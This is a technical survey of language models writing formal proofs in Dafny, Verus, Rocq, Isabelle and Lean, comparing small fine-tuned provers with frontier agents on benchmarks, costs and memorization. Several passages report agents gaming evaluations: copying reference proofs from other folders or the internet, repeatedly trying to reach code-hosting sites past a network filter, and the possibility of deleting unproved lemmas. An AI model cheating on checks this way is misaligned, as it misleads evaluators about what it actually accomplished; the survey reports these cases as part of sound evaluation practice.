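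With a single attempt, the 7-billion-parameter model did as well on DafnyBench as GPT-5.5 at medium effort. AxDafny's loop, in which GPT-5.5 revises its work after errors, raised that model's score from 54.6% to 88.9%, while nine more attempts raised the small model's score by only 1.1 points. Bakšys and colleagues suggest that the small model's size may be limiting its performance.

Results from DafnyPro's small models suggest that training for repair can also help. Banerjee and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 31,000 examples from larger models' successful and failed attempts. They also trained a version of the 14-billion-parameter model on plain-language explanations of Dafny's errors. It did slightly worse on the first attempt than the version trained without explanations, but better after five. The best result, 69.5%, came from using the version trained without explanations for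 the first three attempts and the version trained with them for the last two.

Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 17 points higher in the same scaffold, though it had ten attempts and was tested on the full set of programs. This 2024 model was no longer current when the paper came out in January 2026. The small models' training examples came from other DafnyBench programs, and Banerjee and colleagues report no results for the small models on programs from anywhere else.

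Dafny-annotator's 50.6% in the table comes from 83 test programs that all need annotations, so the comparable figure for ATLAS's model is the 41% above. Dafny-annotator makes the task easier because the model only has to write an annotation. The tool then tries the annotation in each permitted place and keeps the first placement that Dafny accepts. Llama 3.1 8B solved 13 of the 83 programs this way before training and 42 after.

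Poesia and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the programs GPT-4o generated, since training on DafnyBench programs alone left Llama at 13. But the effect depends on the base model, as CodeLlama 7B reached 39.8% with or without them. The test programs came from the same source as part of the training data, and no frontier model was tested.

Re:Form (Yan et al.) introduces DafnyComp, a benchmark in which several functions call one another and the model has to specify them all. The trained 14-billion-parameter model verified 14.0% of 300 programs in one attempt, up from 8.3% before reinforcement learning. The Claude model that wrote its training data verified 2.7%, and other general models verified almost none. Some of the gain from training therefore carried over to programs structured differently from the training data.

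The comparison with general models is weak, however, because the general models had only one attempt and could not run Dafny. To build DafnyComp, Yan and colleagues had general models write the specifications, with up to ten rounds of repair, and kept only the programs that verified. General models with verifier feedback had therefore already solved every task. Part of the trained models' advantage also came from familiarity with Dafny's syntax. After supervised training, even the 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote code that compiled over 80% of the time on the main test set, more often than GPT-4o.

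### Scaffolds around untrained general models

DafnyPro gets most of its improvement from simple aids. One removes the new annotations from each output and rejects the output if the remaining code differs from the original. Another deletes invariants that Dafny can't prove and checks whether the program verifies without them. The model also has eight general hints about Dafny, such as asserting that an array's contents equal the slice from its start to its full length. The solver sometimes needs this assertion, even though the fact is obvious to a person. The hints added about 10 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deleting invariants added about 3, and repairing the damaged benchmark files added nearly 4.

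AxDafny, from June 2026, uses no such hints. Breen and colleagues adapted the simple Lean agent of Requena and colleagues to Dafny. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%), and most of the improvement over a single attempt came in the first five rounds. This is 3.5 points above the 89.2% that Claude Opus 4.1 had already reached with only DafnyBench's original prompts. The paper reports a lead of 6.5 points because it treats DafnyPro's result as the best earlier one. AxDafny's fixed rules protect the specification, and a language model reviews the file for other kinds of cheating. These checks are less strict than DafnyPro's comparison of the code.

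Because DafnyBench leaves little room for improvement, Breen and colleagues also translated 250 competition problems into Dafny specifications. AxDafny wrote verified programs for 56.4% of them and for 28% of the hard ones. GPT-5.5 scored 11.6% in one attempt.

AxDafny verified 75 programs on the easy problems, but only 32 of them passed the competition's own tests. The other 43 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications set no limit on running time, so a model can use a slow algorithm that is easy to verify. Dafny's translation to Python also slowed the programs.

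Recent small models may not need special training if they get feedback. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models write Dafny programs and specifications from contest descriptions. Gemma 4 31B, a general model from Google, produced verified solutions for 10 of 11 problems. The researchers also ran outside test cases to catch programs that verify only because the specification is trivial. Eleven problems are too few for the exact score to mean much, but the result shows that the 7-billion-parameter models of 2024, without special training, are a poor baseline for what small general models can do now.

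### Verus: from exercises to systems code

Small models trained on Verus exercises can do well on similar exercises and still fail on real software. VeruSAGE, by Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025), shows this with a benchmark of 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems, including operating systems, a storage system and a key-value store. The average file has 947 lines, compared with 32 in VerusBench, a set of 150 small algorithms.

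*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* reports that in VeruSAGE's study of agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a coding agent could write these proofs effectively, while cheaper or slightly older models such as o4-mini and GPT-5 could not.

The VeruSyn team wanted a cheaper model that could do the same. They trained Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on their 6.9 million programs and on 4,557 examples from records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 working as an agent, including its reasoning, edits and calls to Verus. For comparison, they trained the same base model on the SAFE and AlphaVerus data. Each model wrote 100 proofs per task, followed if necessary by five rounds of 100 repairs, with no agent or other tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

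| Model | VerusBench (150) | VeruSAGE-Bench (560) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, untrained | 14 | 19 |
| Trained on AlphaVerus data | 27 | 15 |
| Trained on SAFE data | 70 | 11 |
| Trained on VeruSyn data | 83 | 49 |
| o4-mini | 17 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76 | 54 |

Training on SAFE's data raised the score on small algorithms from 14% to 70% but lowered it on systems code from 19% to 11%. Training on AlphaVerus's data had a similar but smaller effect. This is probably because small exercises mostly need loop invariants, which appear in 46% of SAFE's programs and 78.5% of AlphaVerus's, but in fewer than 10% of the VeruSAGE tasks.

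VeruSyn's gain appears on both benchmarks. Its agent records include work on three of the VeruSAGE systems, so the team excluded those three from testing.

On systems code, most of the gain came from the frontier model's 4,557 agent examples. The model solved 41% of the tasks when trained on those alone and 49% when the 6.9 million invented programs were added. It solved 20% with only the invented programs, about the same as before training. Like Goedel-Code-Prover, the small model depends on frontier models for its training.

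Training on the agent examples made the model worse at solving small algorithms with a single output. A version trained without them solved 57% of VerusBench this way, compared with 46% for Claude and 18% for the final model. The final model caught up only with many samples, which take more computation.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a recent model when the team ran these tests, but newer Claude models have since replaced it. It had no tools in them, and the training records give some idea of how much difference tools make. As an agent, it made three attempts at each of the 289 tasks from the three excluded systems, and 524 of the 867 attempts (60%) succeeded. When it wasn't run as an agent, it solved 54% of the tasks from the other systems, with up to 600 outputs per task. The tasks differ, but one agent run may well be more likely to solve a task than hundreds of separate outputs.

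The scoring also slightly favoured the small model. Forty-seven tasks were too long for Qwen's context window, and the team counted them as failures, apparently for every model. The team expects agents to help small models too, but thinks these models may need extra training to use tools.

### The measured cost of a proof

Nobody had comparable cost records for Goedel-Code-Prover, but the VeruSyn team measured costs for both kinds of model on the same tasks. The last column divides the average cost per task, failures included, by the success rate:

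| Model | Setting | Cost per task | Solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeruSyn 32B | 100 outputs | $0.17 | 39% | $0.44 |
| VeruSyn 32B | with repairs | $0.61 | 49% | $1.24 |
| o4-mini | 100 outputs | $3.39 | 15% | $23 |
| o4-mini | with repairs | $16.93 | 24% | $71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 outputs | $8.04 | 46% | $17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | with repairs | $39.24 | 54% | $73 |

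With repairs, the small model solved slightly more tasks than Claude did without them, at about a thirteenth of the cost per task. Repairs raised Claude's score by 8 points, but each extra solved task cost about $390, compared with about $4 for the small model.

These ratios exaggerate what a user would save, because few people would sample Claude hundreds of times on a task it keeps failing. Two projects, a Kubernetes controller and the operating system Atmosphere, account for about 82% of Claude's total cost with repairs, though Claude solved only 6% and 31% of their tasks, respectively. On the memory allocator, where both models did better, a solved task cost about $9 with Claude and $0.42 with the small model, a ratio of about 21 to 1, compared with almost 60 to 1 overall.

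The cost figures cover only tokens, at the providers' prices. They leave out the cost of creating the training data, training the model, and running Verus on up to 600 outputs per task. They also don't include Claude running as an agent, which is how most people would use it for this work.

Because Verus checks every proof, a user could run the small model first and send only its failures to the more expensive frontier agent, which would then handle roughly half the tasks. The published totals don't show how much the two models' successes overlap, so the number of tasks they would solve together is unknown.

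## Proofs in existing Rocq libraries

Most of the benchmark tasks so far have been short programs that come with nearly everything their proofs need. The proof of a lemma from a large verified project, by contrast, relies on definitions, earlier lemmas and custom tactics that exist only in that project. Recent benchmarks built from Lean repositories also contain such lemmas, but Rocq has a longer history of large verified projects.

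One of them is CompCert, a verified C compiler. Its developers need lemmas about how the contents of memory correspond before and after the compiler changes a program. Suppose that a corresponds to b under a mapping f, and b corresponds to c under a mapping g. Then a should correspond to c under the combined mapping. Here is the lemma with a proof, in simplified form:

```coq
Lemma memval_inject_compose (f g : meminj) (a b c : memval) :
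  memval_inject f a b ->
  memval_inject g b c ->
  memval_inject (compose_meminj f g) a c.
Proof.
  intros H1 H2.
  inv H1; inv H2; econstructor. auto.
  eapply val_inject_compose; eauto.
Qed.
```

General knowledge of Rocq isn't enough to write this proof. `inv` is CompCert's own shorthand for a case analysis followed by some cleanup, and `val_inject_compose` is a lemma from another file that states the same result for values. A model has to find both in the project, remember them from training, or guess.

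### Rango and CoqStoq

*Rango* (Thompson, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) introduced the small specialized prover that found this proof. Rango uses a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned to write one tactic at a time. Before each tactic, it searches the project for similar proofs and relevant lemmas and adds them to the model's prompt.

To choose the proofs, Rango compares the current proof state s (the remaining goals and the available hypotheses) with every state sᵢ that occurred in an earlier proof P:

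relevance(P) = max over i of similarity(s, sᵢ)

Rango counts a long proof as relevant if it passed through even one state similar to the current one. It measures similarity with a standard search-engine formula that compares the identifiers in the two states and gives less weight to common ones. It picks lemma statements in a similar way. Rango searches only earlier parts of the same file and the project files that this file imports.

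For the lemma above, Rango first retrieved the proof of `val_inject_compose` and adapted its opening steps. It later retrieved a proof from the same file that ended by applying a lemma about values. It also found `val_inject_compose` among the relevant lemmas and applied it to finish its own proof the same way.

Thompson and colleagues trained and tested Rango on CoqStoq, a dataset they collected from GitHub. It has 181,562 training theorems from 2,208 repositories and 10,396 test theorems from 12 other projects. More than half of the test theorems come from CompCert. They removed any training file that contained the exact statement of a test theorem.

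Rango proved 32.0% of the test set with ten minutes per theorem on one GPU. It writes tactics until Rocq accepts the proof or reports an error, and after an error it starts over. Tactician, which reuses tactics from similar proof states without a language model, proved 24.8%, and the older neural system Proverbot9001 proved 19.3%. This made Rango the state of the art at the end of 2024, although Thompson and colleagues didn't test a frontier general model.

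The retrieved proofs helped Rango much more than the retrieved lemmas did. On a sample of 500 test theorems, Rango proved 30.0%, compared with 29.0% without the lemmas, 20.4% without the proofs and 18.6% without either. However, a much simpler version that used only the text immediately before each theorem did nearly as well, proving 31.3% of the full test set, probably because related lemmas tend to be close together in a file.

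Retrieval also provided some of the benefit of training on the project itself. When Thompson and colleagues trained on other files from the test projects, Rango improved from 32.0% to 36.8%, while the version without retrieval improved more, from 17.8% to 25.4%.

### Small models with symbolic tools on seL4

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, gave small models more help from symbolic tools. They worked on seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of C and over 100,000 lines of proof. Its proofs are in Isabelle, but they depend on their project just as the Rocq proofs do. Many use seL4's own tactic `wp`, which generates verification conditions for kernel code.

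One example lemma states that when the seL4 kernel swaps two capabilities (tokens that grant access to its objects), the swap leaves no dangling pointers. The human proof has three steps. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 correctly identified the lemma as coming from seL4, but they misused `wp` and cited lemmas that don't exist. Giving the models several rounds of error messages didn't help.

He and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Mistral-7B, on 181,887 examples, each pairing a proof state with the step a human took next. During the search, the model proposes 128 steps for each state, and Isabelle tries them. If a step names a lemma that doesn't exist, the system substitutes existing lemmas with similar names. If a tactic doesn't apply, the system tries the cited lemmas with other common tactics. It discards any new state for which it finds a counterexample and continues from the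 states the model rates most highly. If the search fails, Sledgehammer tries the 16 best remaining states.

The system proved 77.6% of the test theorems with Mistral and 70.4% with Qwen, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. On parts of seL4 absent from the training data, Mistral proved 69.8%. These figures are approximate, because the paper's failure count implies about 76% overall for Mistral. The paper gives a two-hour limit for all methods, but nearly a fifth of the system's successful proofs took longer. Without those proofs, its score would be about 63%, still well above Sledgehammer's.

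The successes were mostly short proofs. They account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs, and the success rate was around 20% for theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines. In failed searches, about 61% of the errors came from steps that named a nonexistent lemma, method or constant.

He and colleagues also ran a general model, DeepSeek-V3.2, in the same kind of search on 200 of the theorems:

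| System | Proved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 alone | 5.5% |
| with tree search | 12.5% |
| with tree search and retrieval | 33.0% |
| with tree search, retrieval and Sledgehammer | 52.0% |
| Fine-tuned small model with tree search and Sledgehammer | 70.0% |

This is one of the better comparisons between the two kinds of model, because both used a similar search and the gap of 36 theorems is too large to be chance. Fine-tuning was essential for the small models, since both proved almost nothing before it in a tree search without Sledgehammer and nearly 60% afterwards.

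However, the model proposes only one step at a time in this search, which suits a model trained to do that. The search doesn't let a general model read the project's files or plan a whole proof. He and colleagues leave agents to future work. They chose small models partly for their low cost, since the search needs so many proposals. With DeepSeek or GPT-4o, the search cost about $4.10 per theorem.

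### Splitting goals for a hammer

A general model can also split a goal into lemmas and leave their proofs to a hammer. *Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) presents Quarry, in which GPT-5.2 splits a Rocq goal into lemmas and CoqHammer, the hammer from the NTP4VC tests, tries to prove them. The model proposes up to eight splits, and Rocq checks that the lemmas in each split imply the goal, as Lean does for Goedel-Code-Prover.

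Quarry then estimates how hard each lemma would be for CoqHammer. The estimate is a weighted sum of 28 measurements, such as the length of the goal and the number of hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues learned the weights from 200 goals in other projects by comparing splits that led to a proof with splits of the same goal that failed. A split's score is the estimated difficulty of its hardest lemma. Quarry pursues only the split with the lowest score, and splits any lemma in it that CoqHammer can't prove.

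One lemma from graph theory is that removing a certain kind of node doesn't change a graph's maximum degree. GPT-5.2 wrote eight complete proofs, and all failed. Each had the right plan, to prove that the new maximum is at most the old one and at least the old one. But in seven, the model misread the symbol `<=`, which in this project compares positive integers rather than natural numbers. Quarry chose a split into four lemmas with estimated difficulties of 0.12, 0.38, 0.51 and 0.34. This split scored 0.51, the difficulty of its hardest lemma, while a rejected split scored 0.89. CoqHammer proved the first lemma directly, and further splits led to a complete proof.

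The table gives the percentage of theorems proved within ten minutes each. The first two sets each contain 100 theorems from existing Rocq projects, and TransBench58 contains 58 tasks translated from Verus. PALM is an earlier system that retrieves lemmas and repairs whole proofs.

| System | CoqGym100 | Wigderson100 | TransBench58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoqHammer | 19 | 22 | 0 |
| PALM, GPT-5.2 | 48 | 39 | 3 |
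| Quarry without CoqHammer, GPT-5.2 | 41 | 23 | 9 |
| Quarry without ranking, GPT-5.2 | 51 | 49 | 12 |
| Quarry, GPT-5.2 | 55 | 52 | 16 |
| Quarry, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 42 | 5 |
| Quarry, GPT-5.4 | 58 | 54 | 19 |

CoqHammer made a large difference, especially on Wigderson100. The ranking added only two to four theorems per set. These are single runs, so that gain could be noise.

Quarry's only small trained component is the ranking formula, so its results aren't evidence for small language models. They do suggest that a hammer can't make up for a weak planner, since Quarry proved between 28% and 31% of CoqGym100 in three runs with MiniMax-M2.5, a cheaper general model.

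### A general agent on Iris

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system from July 2026 that leaves the choice of strategy entirely to the model. Aria gives a whole lemma to Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, which reads the project's files and writes a complete proof. Rocq checks the proof, and if it fails, the agent gets the failing step, the error message and the open goal. The agent can retry up to 30 times, with access to its earlier attempts.

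Aria stops any tactic that runs for more than 300 seconds. It also rejects new imports, new axioms and `Admitted`, Rocq's equivalent of `sorry`. Another check confirms that the original lemma is still in the file, because the file would still compile if the agent deleted the lemma it couldn't prove.

The main test was Iris, a framework for proving that concurrent programs with shared memory are correct. Kan and colleagues removed the proof of every lemma in its four core modules that the original authors had fully proved. They also tested Aria on RustBelt's proofs about Rust library types such as `Arc` and `Mutex`, on the regular-language library reglang, and on three files of Iris that nobody had yet ported to Lean. Aria proved every lemma:

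| Project | Lemmas | Proved on first attempt | Most retries | Mean model time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core | 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 | 321 s |
| RustBelt libraries | 217 | 73% | 13 | 706 s |
| reglang | 318 | 75.5% | 6 | roughly 350 s |
| Lean port of Iris | 72 | 90.3% | 1 | 97 s |

The Iris run took about 380 hours of model time, including 4.7 hours on the hardest lemma. Kan and colleagues used a subscription instead of paying per token, so they report no cost per proof.

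Opus 4.7 had no failures, so the only evidence about Aria's limits comes from weaker models. Given 40 Iris lemmas with short proofs, the open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also proved them all, though Kimi took about seven times as long as Opus. Kan and colleagues report that when proofs ran beyond about fifty lines, the open model often used all 30 retries without success, but they give no counts.

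The Aria paper concludes that a fixed proof strategy is unnecessary and limiting. Its results support "unnecessary" for a model as strong as Opus 4.7. Showing that a fixed strategy is limiting would require running the same model inside one, such as Quarry's, which the paper doesn't do. It also doesn't test Aria with individual parts removed, so the effect of each check, or of remembering earlier attempts, is unknown. No small specialized prover has been tested in the same loop.

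### Rango and Aria on reglang

Kan and colleagues chose reglang because it was Rango's worst project in CoqStoq. Rango proved 42 of its 318 theorems (13.2%), and Tactician proved 38. Aria proved all 318, but under very different conditions:

| | Rango | Aria |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned for Rocq | Claude Opus 4.7, general |
| Time per theorem | limit of 10 minutes | no overall limit; longest 5.8 hours |
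| Attempts | as many as fit in the time | one, plus up to 30 retries |
| After an error | starts again without the error message | revises with the error and open goal |
| Other proofs in the project | up to 1,024 tokens of retrieved proofs | any source file on disk |

Extra time can explain only part of the gap. Aria averaged about six minutes, which is below Rango's time limit, although Opus 4.7 uses far more computation per minute than Rango's model.

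Error messages can't explain most of the difference between Aria and Rango either. Aria proved about 240 of the theorems on its first attempt, before Rocq had rejected anything, and it blocks the agent from compiling the project itself, so retries account for at most 78 of the 276 additional theorems. Rango had more feedback before its first error, since it received Rocq's new proof state after every tactic. The rest of the difference must come mainly from the model and the information it could access or had memorized.

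Access to neighbouring proofs may have mattered a lot. Kan and colleagues found that Aria often looked for a similar lemma and adapted its proof, which is also how Rango's retrieval works, but Aria could read whole files, including later ones in the project. It is unclear how many human proofs those files still contained, because Kan and colleagues write in one place that only the proof under test was missing and in another that all the target proofs were. In the second case, Aria would have seen mostly its own earlier proofs.

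### Published proofs in the training data

Iris, RustBelt and reglang are all public, so their proofs may well have been in Claude Opus 4.7's training data. Kan and colleagues ran the agent without access to the internet or the projects' version history, which prevented it from looking up the proofs but not from reproducing any it was trained on.

The Aria paper argues that the model didn't rely on memory, because its proofs differ from the published ones except for trivial one-line lemmas. But the paper reports no measure of how much they differ. A model could also remember the important lemma or case split and write the rest differently. Aria has a second agent that rewrites accepted proofs to improve their style, so the final text may not show what the model first wrote.

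The other systems offer some evidence on how much prior exposure helps. Thompson and colleagues tested Rango on two projects that began after its base model's training cutoff. Rango proved 30.1% of their theorems, close to its 32.0% on CoqStoq. But its lead over Tactician, which has no pretrained language model that could have memorized the proofs, shrank from 29% to 6%. Exposure may have helped Rango on the older projects, or the two new ones may have suited Tactician.

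For seL4, He and colleagues found that generated proofs had low similarity to human proofs, and that the similarity fell as proofs got longer. Their models' near-zero scores before fine-tuning are stronger evidence against memorization, since any memory of seL4 from pretraining was evidently of little use by itself. Quarry's score fell from over 50% to 16% on TransBench58, whose tasks have no known public Rocq proofs. Zhang and colleagues also describe those tasks as harder, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the drop.

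Aria's best evidence against memorization is the Lean port of Iris. The 72 lemmas had no Lean proofs that the model could have memorized, and the agent proved 65 of them on its first attempt. But the Rocq versions of these files are public, so the model could have memorized the arguments and only had to translate them. The lemmas were also easy. The Lean files split the material of 49 Rocq lemmas into 72 smaller ones, and none needed more than one retry. The result shows that Aria can write new proofs in a second language, but it shows little about how memorization affected the proofs that took hours in Rocq. It would be more informative to test Aria on a project first published after Opus 4.7's training cutoff, the kind of test Thompson and colleagues ran for Rango.

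## Whole Lean repositories: VeriSoftBench and Vero

Aria proved every lemma it attempted in the Rocq libraries, but no specialized prover ran under similar conditions. The comparison is more direct in Lean, where both specialized provers and general models have attempted VeriSoftBench, a February 2026 benchmark of single theorems from existing repositories. Vero, from August 2026, requires an agent to complete a whole repository, including the code in one mode.

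A repository is a project of many files that import one another. As in the Rocq projects, a theorem in one file may need definitions and lemmas from several others. The way a function is written in one file can also determine how hard it is to prove theorems about it in another.

### The dependencies of one theorem

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSoftBench*, illustrate this with a theorem from a course on compiler verification. It concerns a small programming language with two definitions of what it means to run a command. In slightly rewritten form:

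```lean
theorem cexec_to_reds (c : com) (start finish : store)
    (run : cexec start c finish) :
    star red (c, start) (.SKIP, finish) := by
  sorry
```

Here `cexec start c finish` means that running the command `c` changes the variables from `start` to `finish`. The relation `red` describes a single step of execution, and `star red` describes a chain of any number of steps. The theorem is that every complete run corresponds to a chain of single steps that ends in `SKIP`, the command that does nothing. Its main dependencies are:

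```
cexec_to_reds
├── cexec        runs a whole command
│   ├── com      the commands of the language
│   ├── store    the values of the variables
│   ├── aeval    evaluates an arithmetic expression
│   └── update   changes one variable
├── red          runs one step
│   └── com, store, aeval, update
└── star         chains steps together (from another file)
```

The natural proof is by induction on the run. For the command "first c₁, then c₂", the induction hypothesis gives a chain of steps that runs c₁ alone, but the theorem needs a chain that starts from the combined command. The proof needs one lemma showing that c₁ can take the same steps with c₂ still to run, and another showing that two chains can be joined into one. Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, has no lemmas about this project's `red`.

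### Curated and full context

VeriSoftBench has 500 theorems from 23 public repositories, on subjects such as compilers, type systems and cryptographic protocols. Xin and colleagues left out theorems that Lean's standard automation could prove alone. On average, a theorem depends directly on about 12 definitions and lemmas from its project, and on about 38 when indirect dependencies are included. The comparable figures are 3 and 3 for VERINA and zero for PutnamBench.

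Xin and colleagues ran each model with two kinds of context. The curated context contains the definitions and lemmas from other files that the human proof uses, plus any definitions behind them. Nobody would have such a list for an unproved theorem, so this setting shows what a model can do with perfect search. The full context contains the whole repository, or as much as fits, and always includes the curated items. Both hide the proofs of the listed lemmas, and both leave out earlier lemmas from the theorem's own file. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with eight samples per task:

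| Model | Kind | Repairs per sample | Curated | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | general | up to 3 | 41.0 | 34.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | general | up to 3 | 31.2 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | general | up to 3 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | specialized, small | none | 5.6 | 5.2 |

Xin and colleagues conclude that provers tuned to Mathlib transfer poorly to software repositories. Goedel-Prover-V2's result fits this conclusion and reverses the first ranking on VERINA, where the prover beat every general model. But the general models could produce up to 32 outputs per task and received Lean's error messages, while the prover produced eight and, according to the benchmark's publisher, utopia-group, got no feedback. On VERINA, 64 rounds of feedback roughly tripled o4-mini's score. A similar effect could explain GPT-5.2's lead over the prover, though probably not all of Gemini's sevenfold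 lead.

Aristotle is a counterexample to the broader claim because it also has its roots in competition mathematics. It works inside a compiled project, so Xin and colleagues tested it on 100 tasks that they could adapt to its version of Lean. It solved 69, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the main test, solved 65 with the same information, a gap well within chance. Aristotle is a specialized system with its own search, whereas the small prover that was far behind Gemini 3 Pro wrote whole proofs.

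This subset was easier because both systems could see the earlier lemmas in the theorem's own file. Without them, Gemini solved 41 of the 100 tasks, 24 fewer than with them. This agrees with the finding on Rango that the text just before a theorem is an especially useful part of the project.

### Deeper chains and wrong names

Xin and colleagues measured the depth of each theorem's dependencies, which is the length of the longest chain from the theorem down through its definitions and lemmas. About half the tasks have a depth of at least five. With curated context, Gemini's success rate was 38.0% at depths of one to three and 21.1% at depths of seven or more. With full context, the rates were 32.6% and 15.6%.

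The curated figures can't all be right, because Gemini solved 41.0% overall but less than that at every depth. The downward trend has better support. The rank correlation between depth and success is −0.36 (−1 would mean that success always fell as depth increased), or −0.21 after removing differences between repositories. Depth also predicts failure better than the length of the human proof, which has a correlation of −0.25 with success, so long proofs aren't the only reason deep tasks are hard.

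In almost half of Gemini's failed tasks, the first error was an unknown name, even when the prompt listed the lemmas from other files that the human proof used. An agent can look up names and try again, which suggests these scores understated what general models could do.

### Coding agents on the 100-task subset

*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, October 2026) reported new results on the Aristotle subset. The coding agents had up to eight samples per task with three compiler runs each, while Numina-Lean-Agent had one sample with up to ten rounds. The scores for the specialized systems come from earlier publications.

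| Scaffold | Model and effort | Solved (of 100) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5, extra high | 100 | $135 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5, low | 99 | $101 |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5, low | 96 | $157 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 97 | $68 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 93 | $69 |
| OpenCode | GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 67 | $45 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Fable 5, low | 86 | $2,011 |
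| Aleph prover | specialized system | 94 | – |
| Aristotle | specialized system | 69 | – |

Logical Intelligence says Aleph reached first place on VeriSoftBench. Ordinary coding agents have now caught up with it on these 100 tasks, for about $1 to $2 per solved task. Aleph's budget and access to information are unknown, so we can't rank the systems by the remaining differences. Aristotle's score of 69 is from February and may not reflect its current version.

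The choice of coding agent mattered more than which of these general models it used. GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort solved 93 tasks in Codex and 67 in OpenCode. Lwin's framework adds a search tool that returns lemma statements without proofs and a second session of the model that reviews each candidate proof. With the framework, every Claude Code and Codex configuration reached 100, partly through retries, but OpenCode reached only 70. Lwin ran each configuration once and didn't test the parts of the framework separately.

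These near-perfect scores would probably be lower on the full benchmark. The subset contains 47 tasks from one library for cryptographic circuits and none from lean-mlir, a compiler project that accounts for 59 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. With curated context, Gemini 3 Pro solved only 10% of the lean-mlir tasks.

Some of the solved tasks also rely on forbidden axioms. Twelve of the 100 tasks can inherit these axioms from lemmas in their repositories, six of them because a lemma in the chain has an unfinished proof. Xin and colleagues had meant to exclude such theorems. Rejecting these axioms lowers the Claude Code and Codex scores without Lwin's framework to between 82 and 89.

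The repositories are public, so agents could cheat by looking up the proofs. Lwin found that some agents in earlier runs had copied the reference proofs from another folder on the machine or from the internet. Later runs blocked both routes. During the Numina-Lean-Agent evaluation, the agent tried to reach public code-hosting sites on 26 of 86 audited tasks, and the network filter blocked all 425 requests.

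### Completing a repository in Vero

VeriSoftBench supplies a finished project with one proof missing. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to prove every specification of a project, up to 203 of them. The projects are 43 repositories translated into Lean, 30 from Python and 13 from Dafny, Verus and Rocq, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. No Lean proofs of these translations were public, so a model couldn't have memorized them, though it could know the arguments from the originals.

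In proof-only mode the agent gets a reference implementation. In code-and-proof mode it must write the functions too. Each specification is a statement about an arbitrary implementation, as in this simplified example of a bank ledger:

```lean
structure RepoImpl where
  createAccount : AccountId → Ledger → Ledger
  accountExists : AccountId → Ledger → Bool
  getBalance    : AccountId → Ledger → Option Balance

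def spec_create_zero_balance (impl : RepoImpl) : Prop :=
  ∀ id ledger, impl.accountExists id ledger = false →
    impl.getBalance id (impl.createAccount id ledger) = some 0
```

The specification is that a new account has a balance of zero. It involves three functions, so rewriting any of them can break its proof.

This format also lets an agent prove that the benchmark is wrong. In proof-only mode, it can prove that the reference implementation fails some specification. In code-and-proof mode, it can prove that no implementation satisfies a specification S, written ¬∃ impl, S(impl), or that several specifications can each be satisfied alone but not together. GPT-5.5 proved such a contradiction between two specifications for a function that decodes characters. The first required a special result for "=", while the second required the function to reject every character between "9" and "A"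 in the standard character table, a range that includes "=".

Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex found 38 faulty specifications this way during development, 25 of them independently of each other. Ye and colleagues repaired them before the evaluation, whereas users of VERINA and CLEVER found such errors after publication. The audit can't detect a specification that is too weak, because a weak specification is easy to satisfy.

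### Vero's scores by mode

Each agent had 90 minutes per repository, with Lean and full access to the files. A repository counts as solved only if the agent proves all its specifications. The percentages in brackets are the share of individual specifications proved:

| Model | Scaffold | Code and proof | Proof only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high effort | Codex | 27 of 43 (87%) | 25 of 43 (86%) |
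| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high effort | Claude Code | 8 (60%) | 10 (73%) |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | Codex | 2 (65%) | 6 (60%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, extra high effort | Claude Code | 2 (47%) | 2 (46%) |

All four configurations use general models, and newer releases have replaced them. Some of GPT-5.5's lead comes from speed. Claude Opus 4.8 had written a median of 195 lines of proof after 30 minutes of code-and-proof work and 811 by the deadline, so it might have finished more repositories with more time.

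Ten repositories were not fully solved by any configuration in either mode. The paper's abstract states that the strongest agent closed no specifications on the hardest repositories, but this depends partly on the mode. GPT-5.5 scored zero on three repositories in code-and-proof mode, but in proof-only mode it proved 36 of 46 specifications in one of them and 27 of 48 in another. Only the third, a construction of the real numbers translated from Rocq, had no specifications proved in any run.

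The count of solved repositories also depends on which proofs the grader accepts. On base58, a library that encodes data as text, GPT-5.5 at extra high effort proved 25 of 53 specifications in code-and-proof mode. The grader rejected its proofs of the other 28 because they used `native_decide`. ProofBench accepts such proofs, so this repository would count as solved under its rule.

### Choosing a program that is easy to verify

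The functions in the munkres repository have to assign workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference implementation uses the Hungarian algorithm, an efficient method with a complicated internal state. To prove that its result is optimal, an agent has to find an invariant that connects this state to the best assignment. All four configurations proved the same 12 of 19 specifications and failed on the rest.

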